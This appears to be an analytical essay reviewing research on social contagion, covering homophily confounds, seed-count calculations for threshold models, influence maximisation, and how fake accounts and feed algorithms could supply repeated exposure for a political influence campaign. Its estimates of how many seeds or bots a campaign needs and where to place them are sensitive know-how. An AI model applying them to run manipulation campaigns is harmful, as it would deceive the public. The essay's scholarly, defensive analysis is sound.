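Homophily, the tendency of similar people to befriend each other, can by itself look like reinforcement. Suppose that football fans repost 20 per cent of the match clips they see, other people repost 2 per cent, and each exposure works independently. Fans' friends are mostly fans, so fans might make up 20 per cent of people with one contact who has posted a clip, but 80 per cent of people with two such contacts.

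On these numbers, 5.6 per cent of people with one posting contact repost the clip, compared with 29.6 per cent of people with two. If each exposure had an independent 5.6 per cent chance of leading to a repost, two exposures would raise the rate to only 10.9 per cent. A researcher who couldn't tell who the fans were would attribute the remaining gap of roughly 19 points to reinforcement, although there was none. *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* (2023) concerns a related bias, which arises when researchers are unsure how easily something spreads in different settings.

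News from outside the network causes a similar problem. Three friends may post about an election result within minutes, and a fourth soon after. The fourth seems to have responded to the other three, but all four may have heard the result on the radio.

Platforms also decide which posts people see. In *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026) studied likes on 308 local news posts among about 290,000 users of VKontakte, a Russian social network. People with one friend who had liked a post were about four times as likely to like it as people with none, though the estimates fell when the researchers counted only friends who had liked it before the person did. For a given number of friends who had liked a post, likes were more common when those friends came from separate social circles.

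But likes by friends of friends also predicted a person's own like, even when none of that person's direct friends had liked the post. When the researchers included these more distant likes and the links among friends in their model, the number of friends who had liked the post became a negative predictor. That reversal may be partly a statistical artefact, because the number of friends and the number of social circles were almost impossible to separate. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov suggest that VKontakte's ranking system may have shown people posts that were popular nearby in the network, but they couldn't check because they had no record of what appeared in anyone's feed.

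Even complete records of who adopted an idea and when may not show whether it needs repeated exposure to spread, because ideas affect one another. Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, modelled two simple contagions that help each other spread. Suppose someone who believes a rumour about a vaccine has a 1 per cent chance of passing it on at each contact, but a 7 per cent chance if they also distrust the health ministry. The average chance is 1.6 per cent if 10 per cent of believers distrust the ministry, and 4 per cent if half do.

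When the rumour and the distrust spread together, the rumour seems to become more contagious as more people believe it. A researcher who tracks only the rumour would see the same growth curve that social reinforcement produces. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues proved that the two models are equivalent in a population where everyone mixes with everyone else. They then simulated contagions on a clustered network of 10,000 people and counted how many of each person's contacts had already adopted when that person did. The counts distinguished both processes from an ordinary simple contagion but not from each other.

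Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues concluded that measuring social reinforcement is practically impossible because countless other ideas spread at the same time. This conclusion is more convincing for data on ordinary posting than for experiments, where it is too pessimistic. If an experiment randomly assigns how many of a person's friends receive encouragement, people with one encouraged friend and people with two should hold much the same other ideas on average. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025), a review of interacting contagions, raises the same difficulty and suggests that apparent reinforcement can be used as a sign that contagions are interacting.

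A growth curve by itself is even weaker evidence. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* (Sprague and House, 2017) found that a complex model matched the rapid rise and long decline of online fads where a simple one often failed. But interacting simple contagions can produce such curves too. Exponential growth doesn't rule out complex contagion either. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, moderate reinforcement produced almost the same exponential growth as none at all, because early on few people have two contacts who have already adopted. Growth was faster than exponential only when reinforcement or contagiousness was very high.

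### Sorting adoptions after the fact

Newer methods use more detail than a growth curve provides. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) compares the order in which people adopt with their positions in the network. People with many contacts tend to adopt early in a simple contagion, but late if adoption requires a fixed share of their contacts to have adopted first. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) applies topology, the mathematics of shape, to the same problem.

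Different people may adopt the same hashtag for different reasons, so Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, classified each adoption separately as simple, complex or spontaneous (coming from outside the network). They used only the behaviour of the person and that person's contacts. Much of the evidence comes from timing. Someone with a strict threshold adopts as soon as enough of their contacts have, whereas someone who adopts long after their first exposure probably didn't do so by simple contagion, since they had already passed up many chances to adopt.

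Andres and colleagues tested two methods for classifying simulated adoptions by mechanism. One calculates how likely each mechanism is to have produced the observed sequence of events. The other is a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. When given the adoption probabilities and thresholds used in the simulation, the likelihood method classified 87 per cent of cases correctly and the random forest 82 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When the likelihood method had to estimate those values, its accuracy fell to 69 per cent.

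They then applied both methods to 6,274 real adoptions of #GiletsJaunes (the hashtag of the French yellow-vest protests) and related hashtags, and the two sets of results hardly agreed.

| Method | Simple | Complex | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 4,440 | 1,447 | 387 |
| Random forest | 970 | 349 | 4,955 |

The main problem was probably the delay between being convinced and posting. Someone convinced by one tweet in the morning may not post until the evening, after seeing five more, and so appear to have needed six. Andres and colleagues built such delays into a new simulation and retrained the random forest, which then classified 72 per cent of simulated cases correctly. On the French tweets, it labelled most adoptions simple and the fewest spontaneous, almost the reverse of the earlier random forest's result.

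Nobody knows how those tweets actually spread, so the final classification can't be checked. If it is right, even a hashtag for a divisive protest movement spread mainly through independent exposures. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that political content generally needs several sources. It would still be consistent with Romero and colleagues' finding that repetition helps, because people can need many exposures to a simple contagion before they adopt it.

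### Rumours and repeated reposts

The studies whose content is closest to that of a political influence operation are observational. Casanova and Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond the "Truth"*, collected nearly 15 million posts from Truth Social, a platform with mostly conservative American users. They focused on the weeks around the 2024 presidential election and used a language model to help identify just under 100,000 posts that contradicted official information about how elections work. A user's chance of sharing such a rumour rose steadily with each additional exposure.

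This is some of the most relevant evidence on disputed claims, but it doesn't show that people needed several sources. Casanova and Alvarez counted exposures, so several posts from one account could have had the same effect as posts from several accounts. They link the result to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find repeated statements more believable, which doesn't require a second source. Homophily is also a serious problem on a platform where most users share the same politics, because those who saw a rumour most often may have been those most inclined to believe it.

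Repetition by one account seems to do less for a post's overall reach. Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Attentional DoS*, examined 4.43 billion reposts on X between April 2025 and March 2026, covering posts classified as Japanese that had drawn at least 1,000 reactions. Nearly 900,000 of these posts were reposted three or more times by the same account. Later growth in a post's audience depended less on the number of repeats than on the reach of the accounts making them. Toya and colleagues interpret repeat reposting mainly as reaching the same audience again. This fits the idea that new sources matter more than new messages, although the study measured audiences and not how many sources each person needed.

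The case for reinforcement is therefore strongest for a free product recommended by real friends, and reasonable for joining a health forum or repeating a cheerful hashtag. For disputed political claims, researchers have found that repetition is associated with more sharing, but none of the studies here randomly varied how many contacts endorsed such a claim. It is still unknown how large p₁ and p₂ are for these claims, or whether people would respond to several unfamiliar accounts as the mobile customers did to two friends.

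## How many seeds would a campaign need, and where?

If people wait for several sources before repeating a claim, a campaign needs enough early supporters, or seeds, to supply them. Theorists can calculate that number for idealised networks, and it depends heavily on where the seeds are. If everyone needs four sources, four seeds can be enough in one network, while another of the same size needs more than 300. These calculations assume that every seed is a real member of the network whose contacts take notice of them, so fake accounts may do worse.

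### Scattered seeds

In the strict threshold model, which mathematicians call bootstrap percolation, each person adopts once r of their contacts have, and never reverts. Physicists introduced it in 1979 as a simplified model of magnetic materials, but Janson, Łuczak and colleagues (2010), in *Bootstrap percolation on the random graph G(n,p)*, suggest that it may suit rumours and beliefs. They cite Lewis Carroll's line "What I tell you three times is true", but Carroll's speaker repeats the claim himself, whereas the model counts separate contacts.

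Janson and colleagues studied random networks in which each pair of people has the same independent chance p of being linked. Suppose 10,000 people have 20 contacts each on average, so that p is about 0.002, and everyone has a threshold of two. Two people picked at random then share only 10,000 × 0.002² = 0.04 contacts on average, so two scattered seeds will usually convert nobody.

To find out how many seeds are enough, imagine that adopters tell their contacts about their choice one adopter at a time. After t of them have done so, any other person has heard from at least two with a probability of about (0.002t)²/2. Among 10,000 people, that makes about 0.02t² converts. With a seeds, the total number of adopters is a + 0.02t², and the process continues as long as some of them have not yet told their contacts. This requires

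a + 0.02t² > t, or a > t − 0.02t²,

at every stage. The right-hand side is largest when t is 25, where it equals 12.5. Thirteen seeds should therefore be just enough. The contagion has to get past a bottleneck at about 25 adopters, after which each new adopter brings in more than one other on average.

For any threshold r of two or more, the same reasoning gives a critical number of seeds of

a_c = (1 − 1/r) × [(r − 1)! / (n p^r)]^(1/(r − 1)).

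In the example, the formula gives a critical number of 12.5 for a threshold of two, 105 for three and 251 for four. The last two figures are too low. The formula counts groups of r adopters with a contact in common, so it counts a person who knows more than r adopters several times. Janson and colleagues also give a finer formula that avoids this error and yields critical numbers of about 13, 122 and 320.

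Just below the critical number, seeds gain few other adopters. At a threshold of two, ten seeds lead to a total of about 14 adopters, including the seeds. In large networks, adding one more seed can raise the final total from roughly the size of the bottleneck to nearly everyone. The critical number depends partly on chance. In the example, it varies between random networks with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so six seeds would succeed roughly 2 per cent of the time and twenty roughly 98 per cent.

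A successful contagion can also look like a failure for many rounds. If it starts with 15 seeds and every round goes as expected, there are only 36 adopters after eight rounds and about 105 after thirteen. After sixteen rounds there are more than 3,800, and after seventeen almost everyone has adopted.

### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of 13 applies to one community of 10,000 people. If people still have 20 contacts each, the critical number grows in proportion to the population. In a population of one million, a campaign would need about 1,300 scattered seeds at a threshold of two and about 32,000 at a threshold of four.

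Even a small chance of adopting after hearing from one contact greatly reduces the number of seeds needed. Suppose that people have a 1 per cent chance of adopting after hearing from their first adopting contact, and always adopt after the second. Each adopter then wins over about 0.2 people without help, and the condition becomes a > 0.8t − 0.02t². The right-hand side peaks at 8, so a little over eight seeds are enough instead of 13. If the chance is 5 per cent, each adopter wins over about one other person without help, and even a few seeds may start a large cascade. The calculation therefore matters most for claims that people rarely endorse after hearing them from only one source.

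It also assumes that the seeds are chosen without knowledge of the network. Someone who could see the links might need fewer seeds by picking people with contacts in common. Real networks also contain many more shared contacts than random ones. In *Bootstrap percolation on a graph with random and local connections*, Turova and Vallier (2015) arranged everyone in a random network in a ring and linked each person to the next. Some sets of seeds that had failed in the purely random network then succeeded, but one local link on each side was too few to change how the critical number depended on n and p.

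### Adjacent seeds

Heavy clustering does change the number of seeds needed. If the same 10,000 people form a ring and each is linked to the ten nearest people on either side, everyone still has 20 contacts, but neighbours share most of them. At a threshold of two, two adjacent seeds are enough to convert everyone, as on the ring of twenty.

| Threshold | Scattered seeds, random network | Share of the population | Adjacent seeds, clustered ring |
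|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 0.13 per cent | 2 |
| 3 | 122 | 1.2 per cent | 3 |
| 4 | 320 | 3.2 per cent | 4 |

The contagion needs fewer seeds on the ring than in the random network, but it spreads more slowly. At a threshold of two, it gains nine people on each side of the ring per round and takes 556 rounds to reach everyone, compared with about 17 rounds for 15 seeds in the random network. People would have long forgotten a news story by then. A slow change in what a community regards as normal might last that long if people did not drop out along the way.

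A few adjacent seeds are enough only where the surrounding network is also clustered, as Centola and Macy showed with rewired networks. Guilbeault and Centola (2021) confirmed this for the smallest possible groups of seeds in *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, they seeded each person in turn, along with just enough of that person's contacts to meet the threshold.

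Few real networks are as regular as a ring, and the mobile-coupon study showed that even seeds who know each other may reach few people twice.

### Choosing the best seeds

Marketers have asked a more general version of this question. Given a network and a budget for k seeds, which k people would lead to the most adoptions? Computer scientists call this influence maximisation. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos studied it in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2015), which extends work they first presented in 2003. They showed that finding the best set is computationally hard in the standard models, but that a simple method comes reasonably close in some of them.

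The method is greedy. It first picks the person who would produce the most adoptions alone, then the person who would add the most adoptions to the first person's, and continues until it has k seeds. At each step, a computer estimates these numbers by simulating the contagion many times.

Greedy choice works if seeds have diminishing returns, meaning that each one adds less when there are already more seeds. Suppose the best possible set of k seeds would reach M people. Adding that whole set to the seeds already chosen would bring the total to at least M. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of its members would close 1/k or more of the remaining gap without the others, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After k picks, the gap is at most

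(1 − 1/k)^k × M,

which is always less than M/e, or about 37 per cent of M. The greedy seeds therefore reach at least 63 per cent of the optimum, apart from a small error in the simulations.

Kempe and colleagues proved that returns diminish in a threshold model where each person's threshold is a random fraction, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If someone has 20 contacts who all count equally, one adopting contact has a 5 per cent chance of persuading that person, two have a 10 per cent chance and three have a 15 per cent chance. Across the whole network, the results are the same as if everyone had picked one contact at random in advance and copied only that contact. A new seed adds only the people it can reach through these links whom no earlier seed can reach, and fewer such people remain as the number of seeds grows.

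This model has thresholds but almost no social reinforcement. Two independent exposures, each with a 5 per cent chance of persuading someone, would persuade 9.75 per cent of people, compared with 10 per cent in the model. The 63 per cent guarantee applies to contagions that are nearly simple, and an operator spreading a strongly complex one could not rely on it.

With fixed thresholds, later seeds can instead add more than earlier ones. On the clustered ring with a threshold of three, three adjacent seeds convert all 10,000 people, but one or two seeds convert nobody else. Greedy selection therefore gives no reason to prefer any person for the first two seeds. If those two are chosen at random, they will almost certainly be too far apart for any third seed to help, and the total will stay at the three seeds themselves.

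A cleverer method could solve the ring easily, but no efficient method is likely to work on every network. To show this, Kempe and colleagues described a large crowd whose members adopt only after everyone in a certain group has. Each possible seed sways part of that group, so k seeds bring in the whole crowd if together they sway the entire group, and none of it otherwise. Finding out whether such a set of k seeds exists means solving set cover, a classic hard problem. They concluded that for fixed thresholds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, where n is the number of people in the network and ε is any positive number, however small. Any guarantee for a large network would therefore be too weak to be of much use.

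The proof assumes that P and NP are different, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, with a faster algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT. That algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it does not extend to NP problems in general. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), so the hardness result stands.

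This result concerns the worst possible networks, and the problem may be much easier on ordinary ones. Where the result applies, defenders also have no general method for finding the group whose conversion would do the most damage.

### Why well-connected people can be poor seeds

In a complex contagion, it matters whether a seed's contacts know each other, as well as how many there are. The common shortcut of picking the people with the most contacts makes sense for a simple contagion, because each contact is another chance to pass it on. Suppose a celebrity has 500 followers who aren't linked to each other. If everyone's threshold is two, the celebrity's endorsement gives each follower only one source and converts none of them. Someone with ten close friends who all know each other needs only one of those friends as a second seed to convert the other nine.

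People who connect otherwise separate groups are poor seeds for the same reason, since their links between the groups are long ties.

Guilbeault and Centola's measure of influence takes this into account. They define a person's neighbourhood as that person and all their contacts. The width of the bridge from one neighbourhood to another is the number of people in both, plus the members of the second who have a contact in the first. (Centola and Macy had counted links instead of people.) A bridge is wide enough if its width is at least the threshold. A complex path is a chain of such bridges, and its length is the number of steps the contagion takes along it.

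A person's complex centrality is the average length of the complex paths from their neighbourhood to everyone outside it, with a length of zero for anyone the contagion can't reach. People score highest when their neighbourhoods can start long chains of adoption that reach many others. One drawback is that the score combines reach with distance, so if two people's neighbourhoods can each reach the entire network, the person with the longer paths scores higher, even though the contagion would take longer to spread from their neighbourhood.

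Guilbeault and Centola compared this measure with five standard ones, including the number of contacts, on friendship networks from 74 American school communities. For each measure, they seeded the top-ranked person and enough of that person's contacts to meet a threshold of two to six. Seeds chosen by complex centrality produced significantly more adopters than seeds chosen by any other measure. At a threshold of one, the seeds from every measure reached everyone, and above six, hardly anything spread.

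That success is partly built into complex centrality, because calculating it involves working out where the contagion would spread from each neighbourhood. A better test uses records of how a microfinance programme spread through 43 villages in southern India. Households with high complex centrality were more likely than those that scored high on the standard measures to have contacts who joined after them. Among the village leaders who introduced the programme, only complex centrality identified households with a significant effect on its spread.

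At the village level, the average length of complex paths had a correlation of 0.41 with the share of households that joined. With only 43 villages, the plausible range is 0.04 to 0.69, so the relationship could be strong or almost absent. Nobody assigned the seed households at random, so the most influential households may have differed from the rest in ways that the researchers' controls for wealth and status did not capture.

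The best place for seeds also depends on why people are hesitating. Centola argues that people who doubt whether something is true look to others like themselves, while people who worry about disapproval want to see support from several different groups. In the Facebook campaign for same-sex marriage, people were readier to change their profile picture once relatives, colleagues and old school friends had all done so. If that is right, a tight cluster of seeds may make a claim credible, but four supporters from one clique might do little more than one to make it safe to endorse in public.

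### Seeding trials

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of the Indian data. Lori Beaman and colleagues trained two farmers in each of many villages in Malawi to use a new planting method. In some villages, they chose the two farmers using a model that assumes people need to learn from more than one source before adopting something new. In others, agricultural advisers chose them in the usual way. The method spread better in the villages where the researchers used the model, and they concluded that most farmers had to learn from several people before trying it.

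Edoardo Airoldi and Nicholas Christakis ran a trial of health education in Honduran villages. They varied the share of households that received it and how they chose those households. In some villages they picked households at random, and in others they asked randomly chosen people to name friends and picked the friends' households. Such friends tend to have more contacts than average. For several health practices, choosing friends reduced the share of households that had to be taught before the practice spread through the village.

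The Honduran result gives some reason to doubt the case against well-connected seeds, but it applies to popular villagers whose neighbours probably also knew each other, not to celebrities with thousands of unconnected followers. Advice about newborn babies may also need less reinforcement than an unfamiliar way of farming. Both trials relied on trusted local people who had spent time learning something useful, so the results are probably an upper limit on what seeding a disputed political message could achieve.

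In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Centola and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to overturn an established convention. Members of small online groups repeatedly met in pairs and earned money if they gave the same name to a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The whole group switched when this committed minority made up about 25 per cent of it, and smaller minorities generally failed.

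In a community of 10,000, a quarter is 2,500 people, almost 200 times the 13 scattered seeds in the earlier example. The numbers differ mainly because people in the experiment lost money whenever they failed to match a partner who kept to the old name, so those who had not switched held everyone else back. In bootstrap percolation, people who haven't adopted have no influence. The 25 per cent threshold is also not a constant for public opinion, since the participants had no attachment to the original name and were paid to agree. People who already hold a political view might take much longer to move, or might stop talking to those who disagree.

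### Which communities are exposed

Having more contacts can make a community more or less exposed, depending on the kind of threshold. With an absolute threshold of two, doubling everyone's contacts from 20 to 40 cuts the critical number of scattered seeds in a community of 10,000 from 13 to about three. If the threshold is instead a tenth of a person's contacts, the same doubling raises the threshold from two people to four, and the critical number rises from 13 to about 119. A rumour that needs only a second witness should therefore spread most easily among people with many contacts, while a controversial stand, where silent friends count against joining, should start more easily among people with few. This fits Centola's argument that social movements usually grow at the edge of a network before the best-connected people join.

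Small groups need fewer seeds. In a forum of 500 people with 20 contacts each, the critical number of scattered seeds is about 6 for a threshold of three and 16 for a threshold of four. But converting the whole forum reaches only 500 people, and the contagion needs wide bridges to spread beyond it. The most exposed communities are therefore close-knit ones with many overlapping ties to similar communities, such as neighbouring parishes or fan groups that share members.

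Public scepticism protects much better against scattered seeds than against concentrated ones. In the community of 10,000, raising the threshold from two to three multiplies the critical number of scattered seeds by nine, and raising it to four multiplies it by almost 25. On the clustered ring, each of these increases in the threshold adds only one seed. There, the defence depends on people who refuse even after hearing from several friends, on supporters who drop out, and on narrow bridges to the next community.

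Publicity without adoption can also work against a campaign. Centola's example is Google+, the social network Google launched in 2011 and linked automatically to the accounts of people who used its other services. Everyone knew about it, so everyone could see that hardly anyone was using it, and Centola argues that this made it look like a failure. The network had other problems, and a single case can't show which mattered most. But the same reasoning applies to a contested slogan that thousands of people have seen but none of their friends have repeated. If thresholds are fractional, each silent friend raises the number of seeds the campaign needs.

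## Can fake accounts supply the repeated exposure?

Unlike the seeds in the threshold models, a new fake account starts with no contacts. It can follow real people, but on a platform like X, they will not see its posts unless they follow it back or the platform shows them the posts some other way.

### The follower gap

A fake account can count towards a real person's threshold only if that person sees its posts. If an operator creates 1,000 accounts that all follow one another, each account has 999 fake followers. But if posts reach only followers and no real person follows any of these accounts, no real person will see their posts, even if the operator adds another thousand accounts of the same kind.

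The 13 scattered seeds in the earlier example worked only through their links to everyone else. With 20 contacts each, they had about 260 links. Matching that would take 130 fake accounts with two real followers each. Fake accounts without real followers provide no links to real people, however many there are.

The gap can be closed. The bots in the Danish hashtag experiment averaged more than 600 followers each. But Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, describe earlier research in which political bots tended to have many links to one another and few to human users. Features that recommend friends of friends would not help a group of accounts with no links to real users, because no real user would have a friend who follows one of them.

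### A community that already follows the fakes

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, studied what fake accounts could do once real people followed them. They started with a real network of 10,006 Twitter accounts that had shared news links in June 2017, including at least one link to a low-quality source. The average account followed about 180 others. They added about 500 fake accounts and gave every real user the same chance of following any given fake account, which they call infiltration (γ).

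At each step in their simulation, an account either posts a new message or reshares one from its feed, with equal probability. The feed holds the 15 most recent messages from the accounts it follows. The chance of resharing message m is proportional to

a_m × e_m × r_m,

where a_m is the message's appeal, e_m is the number of times the user's contacts have shared it, and r_m is its recency, which falls as the message ages. If two contacts have shared a message, it has twice the weight it would have after one share. That is roughly the effect of two independent exposures, and Truong and colleagues describe the process as simple contagion. Their fake accounts can supply several sources, but a second source has no extra power to persuade.

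Every message also has a quality score, which is always zero for messages from fake accounts. Truong and colleagues compared the average quality of messages in real users' feeds with that in a simulation without fake accounts. When γ was 10 per cent, quality fell to less than half of that baseline. They also tested flooding, in which fake accounts share each message up to 64 times to make it look popular, and deception, in which every fake message has the maximum possible appeal. With γ at 1 per cent, either tactic reduced quality to around 70 per cent of the baseline. With γ at 10 per cent and both tactics at full strength, it fell to 30 per cent.

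Infiltration did the most damage, but a γ of 10 per cent is much more infiltration than it sounds. The figures below, calculated for 500 fake accounts and 10,000 real users, cover the range Truong and colleagues tested.

| Chance of following any given fake account | Real followers per fake account | Users who follow at least one | Users who follow at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 1 | 4.9 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
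| 0.1 per cent | 10 | 39 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 99 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1,000 | practically all | practically all |

At 10 per cent, the average fake account has 1,000 real followers, more than five times as many as the average real account. Each real user follows about 50 fakes alongside 180 real accounts. Truong and colleagues write that fake accounts can drastically suppress quality even if only a small fraction of the community follows them. That fraction applies to each fake account, but the whole community follows at least some of them.

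The top two rows matter more for complex contagion. When each account has ten times as many followers, about 75 times as many people have two fake sources, because each of those people needs two links. An operator whose accounts each have only a few real followers is therefore much further from exposing people repeatedly than from exposing them once.

The model's results depend strongly on these assumptions. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) used an early version of the model and found that quality dropped sharply once γ reached 1 per cent. But that version had 1,000 fake accounts for 10,000 real users, and each real user followed only three real accounts. At a γ of 1 per cent, the average user also followed ten fakes, which made up more than three-quarters of the accounts in their feed. In the 2024 version, the same γ means about five fakes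 among 185 accounts.

Truong and colleagues also found that fake accounts did less damage when they concentrated on well-connected users or on one political camp, because the fake messages crowded into the same feeds and didn't reach everyone else's. That makes concentration a poor way to lower average quality across the network. But the result is weak evidence about a contagion that needs reinforcement, because concentration also gives people a second source, and the simulation gave second sources no special value.

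### Silencing the other side

Fake accounts might also change a debate without persuading anyone. According to political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence, people keep quiet when they sense that those around them disagree, which makes their side look even smaller. Björn Ross and colleagues simulated this process and added bots that supported one side.

Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused the rules and set them out in detail. Everyone holds one of two opinions and never changes it. Each person also has a fixed willingness to self-censor and a level of confidence that varies. People speak when their confidence is higher than their willingness to self-censor. In each round, their confidence goes up or down according to

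δ = (s − o) / (s + o),

where s is the number of contacts who are openly on their side and o is the number who are openly against them. Contacts who say nothing don't count, whereas they do under a fractional threshold.

Suppose two of someone's contacts speak in support and two speak against, so δ is zero. If one bot joins the opposing side, δ becomes −1/5, and the person loses confidence in every round that the balance stays the same. After five such rounds, even someone who started with the highest possible confidence has none left and falls silent. Their contacts then have one less supporter and may fall silent too. A bot has more influence when few contacts are speaking. If only one contact is speaking, in support, a single opposing bot cancels that contact out, even if the person has twenty other friends who are silent.

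Ross and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, split evenly between two opinions. The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) reports that without bots, each side won half the time. When bots made up 2 to 4 per cent of the network, their side could win about two times out of three, depending on where the bots were and how densely connected the network was. At that rate, the bots changed the outcome of about 16 in every 100 debates.

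Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* called the simulation "methodologically bizarre". The simulation does show that a small group can tip an evenly split debate, but that is the easiest kind to tip. Cabrera and colleagues ran simulations without bots and found that the smaller side had much more difficulty continuing to speak when the split was uneven. When it made up less than about 30 per cent of the population, hardly any of its members still spoke. A few bots would probably struggle to reverse that.

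Ross and colleagues also placed the bots inside the network, some near its centre and some at the edge, so the 20 to 40 bots among 1,000 people had an audience from the start. People linked to a bot heard it as they would any other contact. Their network had no separate communities. Cabrera and colleagues found that dividing the population into more and smaller communities made it less likely that one opinion would disappear from public view, because a minority could remain vocal in some of them. Bots that silenced opponents in one community might therefore have little effect in others.

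Silencing opponents could still indirectly help a campaign that depends on complex contagion, because people may find a contested claim easier to endorse when fewer of their friends openly object. But Ross and colleagues modelled only whether people voice opinions they already hold, so their result is not evidence that bots can persuade anyone.

### One bot that never changes its mind

Keijzer and Mäs asked why bots with few human contacts might still spread their content widely. They used a well-known model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which people influence those who already resemble them. They simulated 144 people arranged in a ring, each linked to the 12 nearest. Everyone held three beliefs, with three possible versions of each.

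At each step of the simulation, one person tells a contact about a belief on which they disagree. The contact adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two already hold in common. If they agree on nothing, the probability is zero, and neither can influence the other unless someone else changes their beliefs. Keijzer and Mäs added one bot with fixed beliefs, including one that nobody else held at the start, and counted how many people ended up with that belief. They varied how many people the bot was linked to and how often it sent messages, each from 5 to 95 per cent of the maximum.

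More contacts and more activity generally made the bot less successful. According to the regression that best fitted the results, about 94 per cent of people adopted the belief when the bot had the fewest contacts and was least active, compared with about 56 per cent when it had the most contacts and was most active. A very active bot quickly wins its contacts over to all its beliefs, which leaves them with little in common with their friends. If two friends agree on two beliefs and the bot changes one friend's mind on both, they no longer agree on anything, so the convert can't pass the bot's beliefs on to the other. A less active bot changes people slowly enough that they can keep influencing their friends.

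This pattern persisted when Keijzer and Mäs let people send messages to all their contacts at once, and when they replaced some or all of the ring's links with random ones. But even the bots they call weak were strong compared with a new fake account. With links to 5 per cent of the population, a bot had about seven real contacts, more than half as many as an ordinary person. At the lowest activity level in the main experiment, a bot still sent seven to eight times as many messages as the average person. In another set of simulations, the least active bot sent only about as many messages as anyone else, but it had 48 contacts.

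The bot succeeded largely because one source can be enough to change someone's opinion in this model, and because the bot's opinion is fixed while everyone else's can change. Even the most active and best-connected bots converted more than half the population on average, which is implausible for a single account on a real platform. Under a strict threshold of two, the same lone bot would convert nobody, however many contacts it had. Keijzer and Mäs give a good reason not to judge a bot's influence by its direct contacts alone, but their result does not show that a poorly connected group of bots can start a complex contagion.

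### When a feed takes the place of a follow

Truong and colleagues describe fake accounts that no real user follows as "isolated, therefore harmless". That is true in their simulation, where posts travel only along follow links. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three ways for posts to travel. With subscription, a post goes to the author's followers. With a network, those followers can pass it on to their own followers. With an algorithm, the platform chooses posts for each user by predicting how that user will respond, and the author can be a stranger.

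Large platforms combine these methods. According to X's published description of its For You feed, updated in May 2026, the feed draws on posts from accounts a user follows and on posts that a machine-learning system finds from other accounts. A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, then ranks them all together. The feed can therefore show a real person a fake account's post even if that person doesn't follow the account.

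However, the fake account then has to compete with every other account on the platform. In 2023, Twitter (now X) described narrowing roughly 500 million posts a day to a handful for each user. Its models estimated, among other things, how likely one user was to interact with another. A new account that no real person has interacted with offers little evidence for such a prediction, although the platform may still recommend its posts based on their content.

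The table of fake followers also gives a rough idea of what a feed would have to do to expose users repeatedly. Suppose 500 fake accounts each post the same claim once, and each user has a 0.01 per cent chance of being shown any given post. In a population of 10,000, about 488 people would see at least one post, but only about 12 would see posts from two or more accounts.

Feeds are personalised, though, so exposure is probably less even. Suppose the feed shows these posts only to the 100 people it predicts will be most interested, and each of them has a 1 per cent chance of seeing any given post. The total number of views is still about 500, but about 96 people see the claim from at least two accounts. Personalisation makes repeated exposure eight times as common but cuts the audience from 488 people to 99. Clustered networks involve the same trade-off between reach and reinforcement, but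 here the feed creates the cluster.

In practice, exposure can be very uneven. According to *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content from the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016. Users this heavily exposed may see several fake accounts make the same claim. But they may already agree with it, in which case the repetition changes little.

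### Does the feed show several sources?

When a feed repeats a claim, the posts may come from one account or from several. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, reports that X's 2026 code lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed, although those posts keep some minimum share of their original score. The code also lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

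Ranking repeated posts by the same author lower makes it harder for one account to fill a feed, which weakens the kind of flooding that Truong and colleagues simulated. It may also leave room for other authors, increasing the number of separate sources a user sees. Ranking posts lower when they come from accounts the user doesn't follow works against new fake accounts in particular, and it partly restores the follower gap.

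Between these two adjustments, codepointer's account describes no deliberate search for agreement among authors. The model scores each post using information about the user and cannot take the other candidate posts into account. If five strangers make the same claim, their agreement doesn't change the score of any of their posts at this stage. A user may still see several of these posts, because if the system predicts that the user will like one, it will probably score the others highly too.

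Code alone can't show how often this happens. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the code does not directly specify how to rank posts. Models learn the ranking from past engagement, and Twitter released neither the models nor the data needed to train them. X published more in 2026, including a pipeline that outsiders can run, but what people see still depends on their histories and on the posts available at the time. To measure repeated exposure, an auditor would have to record real users' feeds and count how many different accounts made the same claim to each person within, say, a day.

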